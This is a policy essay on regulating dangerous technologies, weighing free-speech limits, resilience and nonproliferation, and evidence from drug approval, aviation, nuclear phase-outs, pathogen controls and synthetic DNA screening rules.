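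Evans and colleagues base their remedies on the law and theory of free speech. They want decisions made by a body that is independent of short-term politics and doesn't gain from exaggerating dangers. The advisory board falls short of this standard because the National Institutes of Health chose its members and paid for much of the disputed research. In 2014 the agency dismissed the board's original members just as concern about the research was growing. A funder with that power is more likely to be too lenient than too strict, so independence is worth having to guard against leniency as well as exaggeration.

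The most intrusive restrictions would also have to pass a test that American courts apply to laws that target the content of speech. The government must be pursuing a compelling interest, such as preventing a pandemic, through a narrowly tailored measure that restricts speech no more than necessary. Officials could justify withholding one method more easily than closing a field of research. They would have trouble justifying the suppression of a result that was already widely available, because the measure would achieve nothing.

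Evans and colleagues take the underlying principle from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who in 1972 compared instructions for making bombs from household materials with a pamphlet urging revolution. Both might lead to violence. Scanlon thought people could reasonably let the government ban the instructions, which only give the means to those who have already decided to kill. But a government that bans the pamphlet is deciding for its citizens which opinions they can be trusted to hear. A virus recipe is like the bomb instructions in this respect, while research that embarrasses a ministry is much more like the pamphlet.

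American lawmakers faced a case like Scanlon's first example after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that Senator Dianne Feinstein's original bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Even a justified ban may not work, because a determined researcher can post a paper online, a rival in another country may publish first, and officials may never review privately funded work. Evans and colleagues answer that partial success can be enough when billions of lives are at stake. They note that classified laboratories have done productive science and governments could confine the riskiest experiments to a few sites or even one. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, proposed in 2014 that the United States cut its high-containment laboratories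 from about 1,500 to between 25 and 50.

Their reply is convincing about concentrating experiments, which reduces accidents as well as misuse. It is less convincing about information that has already leaked, because conspicuously trying to suppress a paper can lead malicious readers to it. Secrecy also hinders lawful work. Evans and colleagues cite the charge that classification held back civilian nuclear power by keeping information from firms that couldn't afford the clearances.

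### Resilience or nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments rely too much on keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. They call this approach brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They accept that it was at least somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons, because enriched uranium is a real bottleneck. Even so, enforcement took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. For technologies without such a bottleneck, such as AI, their main example, they expect rivals to catch up within months. Governments would then need ever wider powers over what people may build and publish, and would have to start again with each new technology.

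Some people would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm whatever its source. When computer worms spread, companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, paid people to report flaws and got better at distributing fixes, all without the world restricting access to the internet. Those measures help against attackers nobody has identified, and they still work after a dangerous tool has leaked.

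*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences against harm from AI by the stage at which they act. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, reduce its chance of success by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files, and reduce the damage by planting false documents among the real ones. None of these measures depends on controlling the AI, but the paper recommends them as a complement to controls on the technology, much as countries build flood defences while also cutting carbon emissions.

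Resilience and control are also harder to separate than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Their recommendations for biology include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. Both are chokepoint controls, although they apply to the materials for an attack rather than to AI models. Screening also slightly burdens honest customers. The disagreement is often about where on the path to an attack a government should intervene, and it is usually better to intervene at a late step that few lawful users need than at an early one that everyone shares.

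They admit another weakness in their case. Resilience takes money and cooperation from many agencies, companies and local bodies, and they don't think the US government is good at organising that. Issuing an order to a handful of companies is far easier. Even if their argument for resilience is sound, a hospital remains vulnerable until its computers are repaired.

The best argument for control is that it can allow time to build defences. In 2014 researchers found what seemed to be a new form of botulinum toxin, the most lethal toxin known. There was no known antitoxin for the new form, so they agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. Others then found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the researchers published the sequence in June 2015. Evans and colleagues treat this as a restriction on the timing of speech more than on its content. It was about as good as such a restriction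 can be, because it was voluntary and narrow and ended when the danger had passed.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a delay can help defenders prepare, but they think that for AI it would last only months. Whether a short delay is worthwhile depends on how long the defence takes to build. If defenders need two years and controls keep a tool from attackers for six months, defenders are exposed for 18 months instead of 24. That may be very worthwhile if attacks are frequent or severe, provided that defenders use the six months and can get the tool themselves. If nobody builds the defence, the same attacks come six months later.

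There may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons, so delaying their acquisition has to serve some other purpose. If a government spends ten extra years trying to build a centrifuge plant, it may in the meantime fall from power, make peace with its neighbours or accept a security guarantee. Kemp's emphasis on motives supports using controls this way, as long as diplomats use that time.

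## What strict safety regulation has prevented and what it has cost

Safety rules leave a better public record than export controls do. Airlines make millions of flights a year and drug companies release dozens of new medicines, so researchers can count accidents and inventions before and after a rule changes. There are far fewer reactors and pathogen laboratories, and the disasters people fear from them are very rare, so the best evidence about strict regulation comes from technologies that can't cause a catastrophe.

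### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In September 1960 Merrell applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data were poor and kept sending the application back. In November 1961 the German maker withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe limb deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, several thousand of them in West Germany. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly from samples that Merrell had given to doctors for testing.

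The United States had about four times as many births as West Germany, so prompt approval of thalidomide could easily have harmed thousands of American children. This is probably the clearest success of requiring approval before sale, and it is visible only because other countries allowed the drug to be sold.

Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law that required companies to prove a new drug was effective as well as safe and gave the FDA control over trials on people. A drug could also no longer go on sale simply because the agency had failed to object in time. But the economist Sam Peltzman pointed out that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he tried to measure what the new law had achieved.

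Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman fitted an equation to 15 years of earlier data. It predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already invented. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He then compared what patients lost by going without the missing drugs with what they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

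Fifteen observations aren't many for an equation with three variables. The yearly number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation explains that drop by market conditions and predicts a recovery, which may have been too optimistic. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies, who might have become more cautious even without a new law.

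Britain offers a partial check on how much of the American decline was due to the 1962 law. Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so part of the problem was clearly specific to the United States. But the number of new drugs per unit of research spending also fell in Britain, roughly threefold during the 1960s against about sixfold in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because Britain introduced its own, milder safety checks in 1964. The 1962 law was probably a large part of the cause, but not all of it.

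The law also removed many ineffective drugs from the market. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. That share, nearly a third, is higher than Peltzman's results would suggest, though he could reply that doctors had already stopped prescribing many of these drugs. The rules also seem to have changed how companies promoted their products. According to a Cato Institute essay, drug makers generally promised more and warned less in Latin America than in the United States, where their promotional material had to meet FDA standards.

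According to Reason (1973), Peltzman also estimated that delaying a typical important drug, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, cost about $1 billion, while preventing a typical disaster, such as thalidomide, through two more years of testing was worth about $100 million. He considered such disasters no more likely than such drugs. If thalidomide would have harmed 5,000 American children, $100 million is only $20,000 a child, which looks far too low even for the time. But the streptomycin figure may also undervalue lives, so the ratio could still be about right.

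The FDA stopped thalidomide under the safety review introduced in 1938. Peltzman's estimate of the losses from drugs that never reached the market concerns the requirements that Congress added in 1962, though people often compare the two as if one law had produced both. Someone could accept both findings and conclude that Congress should have left the law mostly unchanged in 1962. The main exception would be the added control over trials, since most of the American victims' mothers got thalidomide through Merrell's testing programme.

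### Safer flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that one air passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By that measure, flying became about 39 times safer.

Design approval can't explain most of this. Airlines in the most dangerous group of countries fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models as airlines in the safest group, under the same type certificates, yet their passengers were about 36 times as likely to die in the latest period. The difference must come largely from training, maintenance, air traffic control and how well local officials supervise them. Governments also license pilots and airlines, so this is evidence against design approval as the main cause, not against regulation in general.

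Many of the most useful aviation safety rules came after a crash. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required airlines to fit a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and such crashes became much rarer. Other improvements owed less to the law. Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and since 1997 American airlines, manufacturers and officials have voluntarily shared safety data and agreed on fixes. The FAA says the risk of death on American airlines fell by 83 per cent in the following decade.

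Nobody has measured how much certification alone contributes to airline safety, because there are no uncertified airliners to compare. The 737 MAX does show the danger when certification fails. The FAA approved a design in which a single faulty sensor could force the aircraft's nose down.

An aviation safety rule can cause deaths if it leads people to drive instead of fly. American parents can hold a child under two on their laps on flights. Thomas Newman and two colleagues estimated in 2003 that requiring a separate safety seat would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes. But parents would have to buy another ticket, and if more than about 5 to 10 per cent of families drove instead, the extra deaths on the road would exceed the deaths prevented in the air. The FAA used the same reasoning when it decided not to require the seats in 2005.

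### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

The costs of strict regulation are much larger in nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident, Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012. Utilities burned imported fuel instead, and household electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) examined whether people died because they heated their homes less.

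The study used monthly records from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Electricity prices generally rose most where utilities had depended most on nuclear power. Because these increases had little to do with local demand, the differences between regions work somewhat like an experiment. A 10 per cent rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3 per cent, and higher prices increased deaths during freezing weather, mainly from heart and circulatory disease. They led to an estimated 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities over four years. These cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, so scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide.

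The national estimate is less certain than the estimate for the cities because it assumes the same weather and the same response everywhere. Even among the cities, Sapporo has about 2,000 hours below freezing a year, compared with about 30 in the cities around Osaka. But the link between prices and deaths held when Neidell and colleagues left out the coldest regions.

They compare their total with the deaths from the accident itself, about 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. This comparison is a little misleading, because closing reactors in 2012 could not undo an accident in 2011. The deaths from higher electricity prices should be compared with those from future accidents that the closures might have prevented. On the same figures, the closures would have had to prevent more than three further accidents like Fukushima in four years to prevent as many deaths as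 they caused. That many accidents were very unlikely, although a single one nearer Tokyo could have been far worse than Fukushima.

The Japanese estimate covers only deaths from cold, not those from the extra smoke of coal, oil and gas. Smoke was the main cost in Germany, where the government closed ten of the country's 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used machine learning on hourly data to predict what each power station would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Air pollution from the extra coal and other fossil fuels killed about 1,100 people a year.

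| Effect of the phase-out | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Less accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Net cost | about 12 |

The biggest number in the table is also the least certain. It is based on a value of $7.9 million per life. At $3 million, among the lowest estimates for Germany, the net cost falls to $6.4 billion. When Jarvis and colleagues used pollution readings from air monitors near the power stations instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion. The version they later published in an economics journal gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. On the other hand, Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* points out that the death toll counts only people living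 in Germany, although smoke crosses borders.

At $12 billion a year, Germany's nuclear phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. A Fukushima-sized accident might cost $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even on average only if Germany otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of such an accident. At the lowest published cost, the break-even chance is still about one in ten.

By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two disasters, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that average rate, if Germany closed 17 reactors ten years early, it avoided 170 reactor-years and roughly a 2 per cent chance of a similar disaster. Even at the lowest published cost, a German accident would have to do about four times as much damage as Fukushima for the policy's benefits to exceed its cost. Someone who cares much more about the worst case than the average might still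 support the policy, and 81 per cent of Germans surveyed in 2015 were in favour.

Both studies concern reactors that their owners had paid for long ago and that were cheap to run. The studies are therefore strong evidence against closing working plants in a hurry, but they provide little guidance on how hard it should be to get a licence for a new one.

### Why American reactors cost so much

Building a reactor in the United States became steadily more expensive as companies gained experience, the reverse of what happens with most technologies. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Design changes can't fully explain the increase, because the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs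 they studied.

For one common design, 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A government cost database listed several causes, including new safety rules, work that crews had to redo when the rules changed, rigid quality checks, poor planning and low morale.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the cost of a nuclear plant's containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work, and about another 30 per cent to design changes. The rest came from crews getting less done for reasons other than direct safety requirements. In one set of interviews, skilled workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their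 scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

The 30 per cent figure for safety applies only to the containment building, whose materials and labour made up just 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in the 1970s and 1980s. Nobody knows how much of the rise in the cost of a whole plant was due to safety. Sorting the causes of the increase also required judgement. Much of the later increase came from a thicker steel shell, part of a new design that could cool itself after an accident without help from operators. The study counts this as research and development, though safety was one of its aims, so the true share due to safety may well be higher than 30 per cent.

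No one knows how much of the spending was worthwhile, either. According to an article from the Cato Institute, regulators wrote some of the rules in response to real accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned through a room full of electrical cables. The article also says that unstable rules made some companies rebuild parts of half-finished plants. That suggests distinguishing the cost of strict rules from the cost of changing them, since a company can meet a standard far more cheaply if it knows the standard before it starts building, and the public gets the same protection.

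The American government now treats licensing as a major obstacle. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. The executive order of May 2025 went much further. It said that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered service, that the Commission charged applicants by the hour for slow reviews, and that it guarded against remote risks while ignoring the harm of going without nuclear power. Besides the 18-month deadline for decisions, the order called for caps on fees and told the Commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer. The administration wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

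Licensing only partly explains those missing reactors. Utilities cancelled dozens of orders in the 1970s and 1980s because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected, and cheap natural gas later undercut new plants. Faster licensing decisions would probably help only somewhat, judging by the two reactors that did get built, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The Commission took just under four years to license them, but construction then took more than a decade, and the cost rose from an initial estimate of $14 billion to over $30 billion.

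### Research on dangerous pathogens

American controls on pathogens began after Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to buy three vials of plague bacteria by mail in 1995. No law barred him from owning them, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. Congress regulated transfers in 1996. It extended the rules to possession after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people.

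*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reviews how the rules affected research. Stephen Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the controls, and co-chaired the committee that first proposed them. The paper's main figures come from Dias and colleagues, who counted scientific papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002 and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not covered by the rules, for comparison.

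| Organism | Controlled? | Papers per $1 million before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on the uncontrolled bacterium also became more expensive. If the same general rise in costs affected all three organisms, adjusting for it leaves a 3.7-fold fall in papers per dollar for anthrax and a 1.5-fold fall for Ebola. The rules may explain much less than that. Funding for research on biological weapons rose sharply after 2001, and a sudden increase in a field's funding often produces less research per extra dollar. Morse adds that the count doesn't adjust for how much of the new work involved expensive animal experiments in high containment, or for universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The total number of papers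 on the two controlled organisms rose.

The rules have also burdened research in ways that are harder to quantify. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of the scientists affected said they had spent research money on security, and over 20 per cent said the rules hampered collaboration. Some laboratories reportedly destroyed their collections of microbes to avoid registering them. Yet in a later survey, 93 per cent of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these organisms.

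The benefits are almost impossible to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, but none of a theft. Officials confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that the missing sample had been destroyed at a shipping depot. Later figures are similar. Official figures for 2018, quoted by the campaign group Judicial Watch, list eight losses and 193 releases, none of which made anybody ill. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025), no incident in 2024 posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

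The absence of thefts could mean that the locks and background checks worked, or that hardly anybody tried to steal anything. A determined attacker might not need to steal the listed microbes, since many occur in nature and someone with moderate training could isolate them. The FBI also blamed the anthrax letters on a scientist at an Army laboratory who had authorised access to the bacterium. Partly because of that case, laboratory security rules later required continuing checks on staff who work with the most dangerous organisms.

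### Disasters that did not happen

It is hard to tell from a clean record whether the pathogen rules work, as with every control on very rare disasters. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, twice its cost. After 50 years, economists can add up $25 billion of costs, but the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence that the rule works, because the chance of avoiding one for that long is 95 per cent with the rule and 90 per cent without it. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the rule worked or did nothing would be 51 per cent confident that it worked after 50 clean years, and 62 per cent confident after 500.

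An economist who considers only the cost of a strict safety rule can easily conclude that it is a waste, but it is also a mistake for an official to claim credit for every year without a disaster.

The benefits lost to strict rules can be invisible too, as Thierer's example of the early internet showed. Nobody can name the drugs that companies failed to invent in the 1960s, but Peltzman could estimate how many were missing because companies had been introducing about 40 new drugs a year. There is no comparable series of pandemics or reactor disasters from which to estimate how many the rules prevented, so comparing measured costs with measured benefits will tend to favour loosening the rules for the most dangerous technologies, whether or not those rules work.

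Near misses provide some evidence about the risk of rare disasters. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the owner put off the inspection for several weeks. Its analysts later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6-in-1,000 chance of damage to the reactor core. Adding up such estimates gives a better idea of the danger than counting meltdowns, but each estimate depends on a model of how the remaining safeguards would have performed. The number of known near misses also depends on how carefully people look for them. Reported laboratory releases, for example, could rise because laboratories have become more careless or more honest about reporting accidents.

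About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, had no full containment building, and its accident in 1986 contaminated much of Europe. The comparison is a good but not conclusive argument for containment buildings, whose costs Eash-Gates and colleagues studied. The explosion at Chernobyl might have broken through one, and the containments at Fukushima leaked.

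Japan's Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plants had the same regulator, but only Onagawa survived the 2011 tsunami. It was closer to the earthquake, but its owner had built it on higher ground. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima disaster partly on a regulator that had grown too close to the industry. Researchers who classify countries by the strictness of their written laws would miss both the precautions Onagawa's owner took and the regulator's weakness.

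### Measuring the two errors together

Drug regulation offers the nearest thing to a full comparison of the harms from approving too much and too little. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, on the condition that it meet review deadlines. Reviews soon took about half as long. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to new drugs saved patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000 years of life. The FDA's slower reviews before 1992 had therefore apparently done patients more harm than good.

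The same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. This suggests that reviewers sometimes rushed, and that the extra staff did more good than the deadlines.

The evidence that blocking a technology does harm is strongest where the alternative is already killing people, as coal smoke and untreated disease do. Germany's closures of its nuclear plants look like a serious mistake on almost any reasonable assumptions. Regulators can also prevent disasters by refusing approval, as a careful reviewer did with thalidomide in the United States, but even an experienced agency missed the danger in the 737 MAX. Those cases involved hundreds or thousands of victims. We can't infer from them how many reactor disasters or laboratory pandemics strict licensing has prevented,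 which could be none or several.

The new deadline for reactor licences will be harder to judge than the one for drugs. Congress gave the FDA money for more reviewers, but the 2025 order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut its staff while allowing its licensing teams to grow. The Commission also decides only a few applications for new reactors a year, and if the deadline makes its reviewers miss something, it may be decades before anyone finds out.

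## How much control a danger justifies

Both sides in the argument over reactor licensing agree that a reactor can do great harm, but they disagree about how much control that harm justifies. People arguing for regulation often skip this question and go straight from "this is dangerous" to "this needs a licence". A licence is justified only if it would reduce the danger enough to outweigh the burden it imposes, and no lighter rule would do nearly as well.

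A hypothetical machine does $1 billion of expected harm a year. A compulsory design standard would cost $50 million a year and prevent 60 per cent of the harm. Licensing every machine would cost $400 million a year and prevent 80 per cent. Licensing is better than no rule, because it prevents $800 million of harm for $400 million. But the standard is better still, because licensing costs $350 million more and prevents only $200 million more harm. Licensing becomes the better choice only if the expected harm is above $1.75 billion a year.

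### Four tests for a rule

A rule for a dangerous technology should pass four tests:

- It is proportionate to the harm, so a heavier burden needs a larger expected loss to justify it.
- It applies where the risk arises, to the people, materials or uses that make the harm possible.
- It is no more restrictive than it needs to be.
- Officials can revise it when they learn more.

Existing law uses some of these tests. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must meet versions of the first and third before it can impose a mandatory rule. *Closing the gap*, a UK government report on regulation and innovation, similarly recommends weighing risks against benefits, considering alternative forms of regulation and getting the timing right.

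Proportionality does little to limit the rules on catastrophic technologies, because almost any burden seems small compared with a pandemic. The other three tests then matter more, but they can conflict with the interests of the people who have to comply. For example, a rule that officials can easily revise is hard to plan around. American nuclear companies had to rebuild parts of half-finished plants because of new safety rules.

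### Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that what they call extraordinary interventions have one or more of three features: they act on anticipated harm rather than harm that has already happened, they restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or they bypass normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. Each feature raises the standard of justification.

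A rule against anticipated harm may prevent nothing. A harm with a one-in-ten chance of occurring has to be ten times as large as a certain one to justify the same restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan add that precaution is harder to defend when a less restrictive measure, such as investing in resilience, would also address the danger.

A government can justify restricting a reactor owner because the owner is responsible for the harm the reactor might cause. When a rule restricts people who aren't responsible for the danger, the government has to show that pursuing the wrongdoers would come too late or be too difficult, and it has to take into account the lawful uses that everyone else would lose. If it bypasses the legislature, those people also lose the hearings and votes in which they could have challenged the evidence. An emergency may justify bypassing the legislature for a while, but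 it is a poor reason for a permanent rule.

| Rule | Acts on anticipated harm? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Yes, for each new drug | No | No |
| Reactor licence | Yes | No | No |
| American rules on listed pathogens | Mostly | Yes | No |
| American policy of November 2026 on synthetic DNA | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

The marks don't measure how burdensome a rule is. A reactor licence has only one, but it can add a great deal to the cost of a plant. The DNA policy has at least two and arguably all three, yet it mainly requires biologists to buy from approved suppliers. The marks can therefore supplement the test of proportionality but can't replace it.

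Kapoor and Narayanan also want anyone who proposes an extraordinary intervention to say how far it would go. For AI, they ask whether supporters would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every new release, or stop researchers from moving between countries. The request is fair because people can't judge whether an intervention is proportionate without knowing its limits.

### Thresholds and tiers

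Governments often try to keep rules proportionate by dividing a technology into tiers. Americans can fly a drone weighing less than 250 grams for fun without registering it. They must register a heavier one, and above 25 kilograms they need special approval. A task force that advised the Federal Aviation Administration in 2015 based the lower threshold on the harm a falling drone could do. A 250-gram drone falls at about 25 metres a second and lands with about 80 joules of energy, which the task force thought would have a 30 per cent chance of killing someone it struck on the head. After allowing for how rarely drones fail and land on someone, the task force expected less than one death in 20 million hours of flight.

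Manufacturers responded by selling drones that weigh 249 grams. That was partly a success, since lighter drones do less damage when they fall. But weight is a poor guide to whether a drone can be misused, because a very light drone can still film the neighbours. The European Union therefore requires owners to register even a light drone if it has a camera, unless it is a toy.

A threshold can also go out of date. The vetoed California AI bill that Tokson praised would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let a regulator define which models are covered, since it can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new bill. But the fixed figure was probably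 meant to assure small companies that the law would never reach them.

### The Norwegian microscope

Export lists can restrict legitimate work because they cover equipment that most people use harmlessly. In late 2018 and early 2019, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology let four visiting Iranian doctoral students use a scanning electron microscope. Laboratories have been able to buy these microscopes since the 1960s, but researchers can also use them to study the aluminium alloys in uranium centrifuges. Norway's export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, and the researcher had no licence.

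After a colleague complained that the laboratory was too busy, a Norwegian university found out that one of its researchers had let Iranians use a microscope without a licence. Times Higher Education's *Norway jails researcher who let Iranians use microscope* (2022) reports that Oslo District Court sentenced him to eight months in prison. The judges thought he might have helped Iran's nuclear weapons programme, but they took four months off the sentence because his department had no clear rules about who could use the microscope.

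A higher court acquitted him because the law exempts basic research that uses publicly available knowledge, so he had not needed a licence. But the case had lasted four years and ended his academic career. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, Håvard Rustad Markussen describes what happened elsewhere in Norway. A professor in Bergen said a colleague had waited nearly a year for a licence to hire a Chinese researcher, and the research centre NORCE stopped hiring from several countries, including China, Iran and Russia. The acquittal did not make administrators less cautious, because they are much more likely to be blamed for a missing licence than for research that never takes place.

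Norway has a reason for these controls. HK-dir's *Export control of technology transfer and international sanctions*, guidance from the country's higher education directorate, warns that foreign states place their own citizens in advanced research groups, for example in materials technology, to acquire knowledge for military use. But a rule based on which instrument a student uses treats someone learning a routine technique the same as someone learning to make better centrifuges.

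Markussen would first ask whether the knowledge is already public and how basic the research is. These factors now count only as grounds for an exemption under Norwegian law. Making them the threshold would be better, although it could miss some real transfers, because practical training can teach a visitor skills that are hard to learn from a published paper.

### The customer, the sequence or the machine

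Companies make DNA to order after a customer sends them its sequence of chemical letters, called nucleotides. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop machine to make its own. Nearly all of this DNA is for legitimate work, but somebody could order part of a dangerous virus. Governments can try to prevent that by placing controls on customers, sequences or machines.

Checking customers is the most direct way to look for bad intentions. A simple identity check might have stopped Larry Wayne Harris from buying plague bacteria, but it would do little against an insider, such as the scientist the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Thoroughly checking everyone who orders a harmless gene would also take a lot of work for little benefit.

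Screening sequences is less intrusive, because software can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and let through any order that doesn't match. But this software can miss new designs, and people can avoid a length threshold by ordering shorter pieces. The American framework of 2024, which the Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* explains, required suppliers to screen orders of at least 200 nucleotides, with the threshold due to fall to 50 in October 2026. Someone trying to stay below the lower threshold would need about four times as many pieces.

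Neither check at a supplier covers a laboratory that makes its own DNA, so the machines that make DNA need controls too. But controlling only the machines would leave mail orders without controls.

The three controls work best together. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and the software flags it along with one in every thousand innocent orders. A million orders would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. Refusing every flagged order would block a lot of good research, but suppliers could reasonably investigate 1,000 customers, though not a million. The sequence should therefore determine how closely a supplier looks at the customer. The 2024 framework partly followed this approach. According to the Center for Health Security, it did not require suppliers to verify a customer's legitimacy if a sequence matched the list but posed no known risk.

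*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how American screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010 and became a condition of federal funding, before an executive order left it in doubt in 2025. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal funding for life science must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more and report any they flag. Their machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

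The policy's main weakness is that it leaves out privately funded buyers, who pose much of the risk. A wealthy group like Aum Shinrikyo could avoid it by finding a supplier that doesn't screen. The president can attach conditions to federal grants without a new law, which let the White House adopt a policy sooner. But the policy is much narrower than one that binds every supplier, which would take an act of Congress.

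Wang (2026) reports several experts' criticisms of new US rules on synthetic DNA in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but worried that people could still split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older ones but doesn't require them to.

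The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from one Republican and one Democrat, could close some of these gaps. It would extend the rule to everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Suppliers would be able to detect split orders without exposing their customers' private information. The rule would also become less restrictive for most customers, because suppliers could offer universities with a good record a faster review and skip customer checks for clearly harmless sequences.

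The penalties in the November policy may cause the opposite problem by leading universities to block harmless work to protect themselves, as Norwegian universities did. An offender can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

Universal compliance may not be achievable. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with DNA still cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. Because an attacker would look for one of the remaining suppliers, Monrad and colleagues also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

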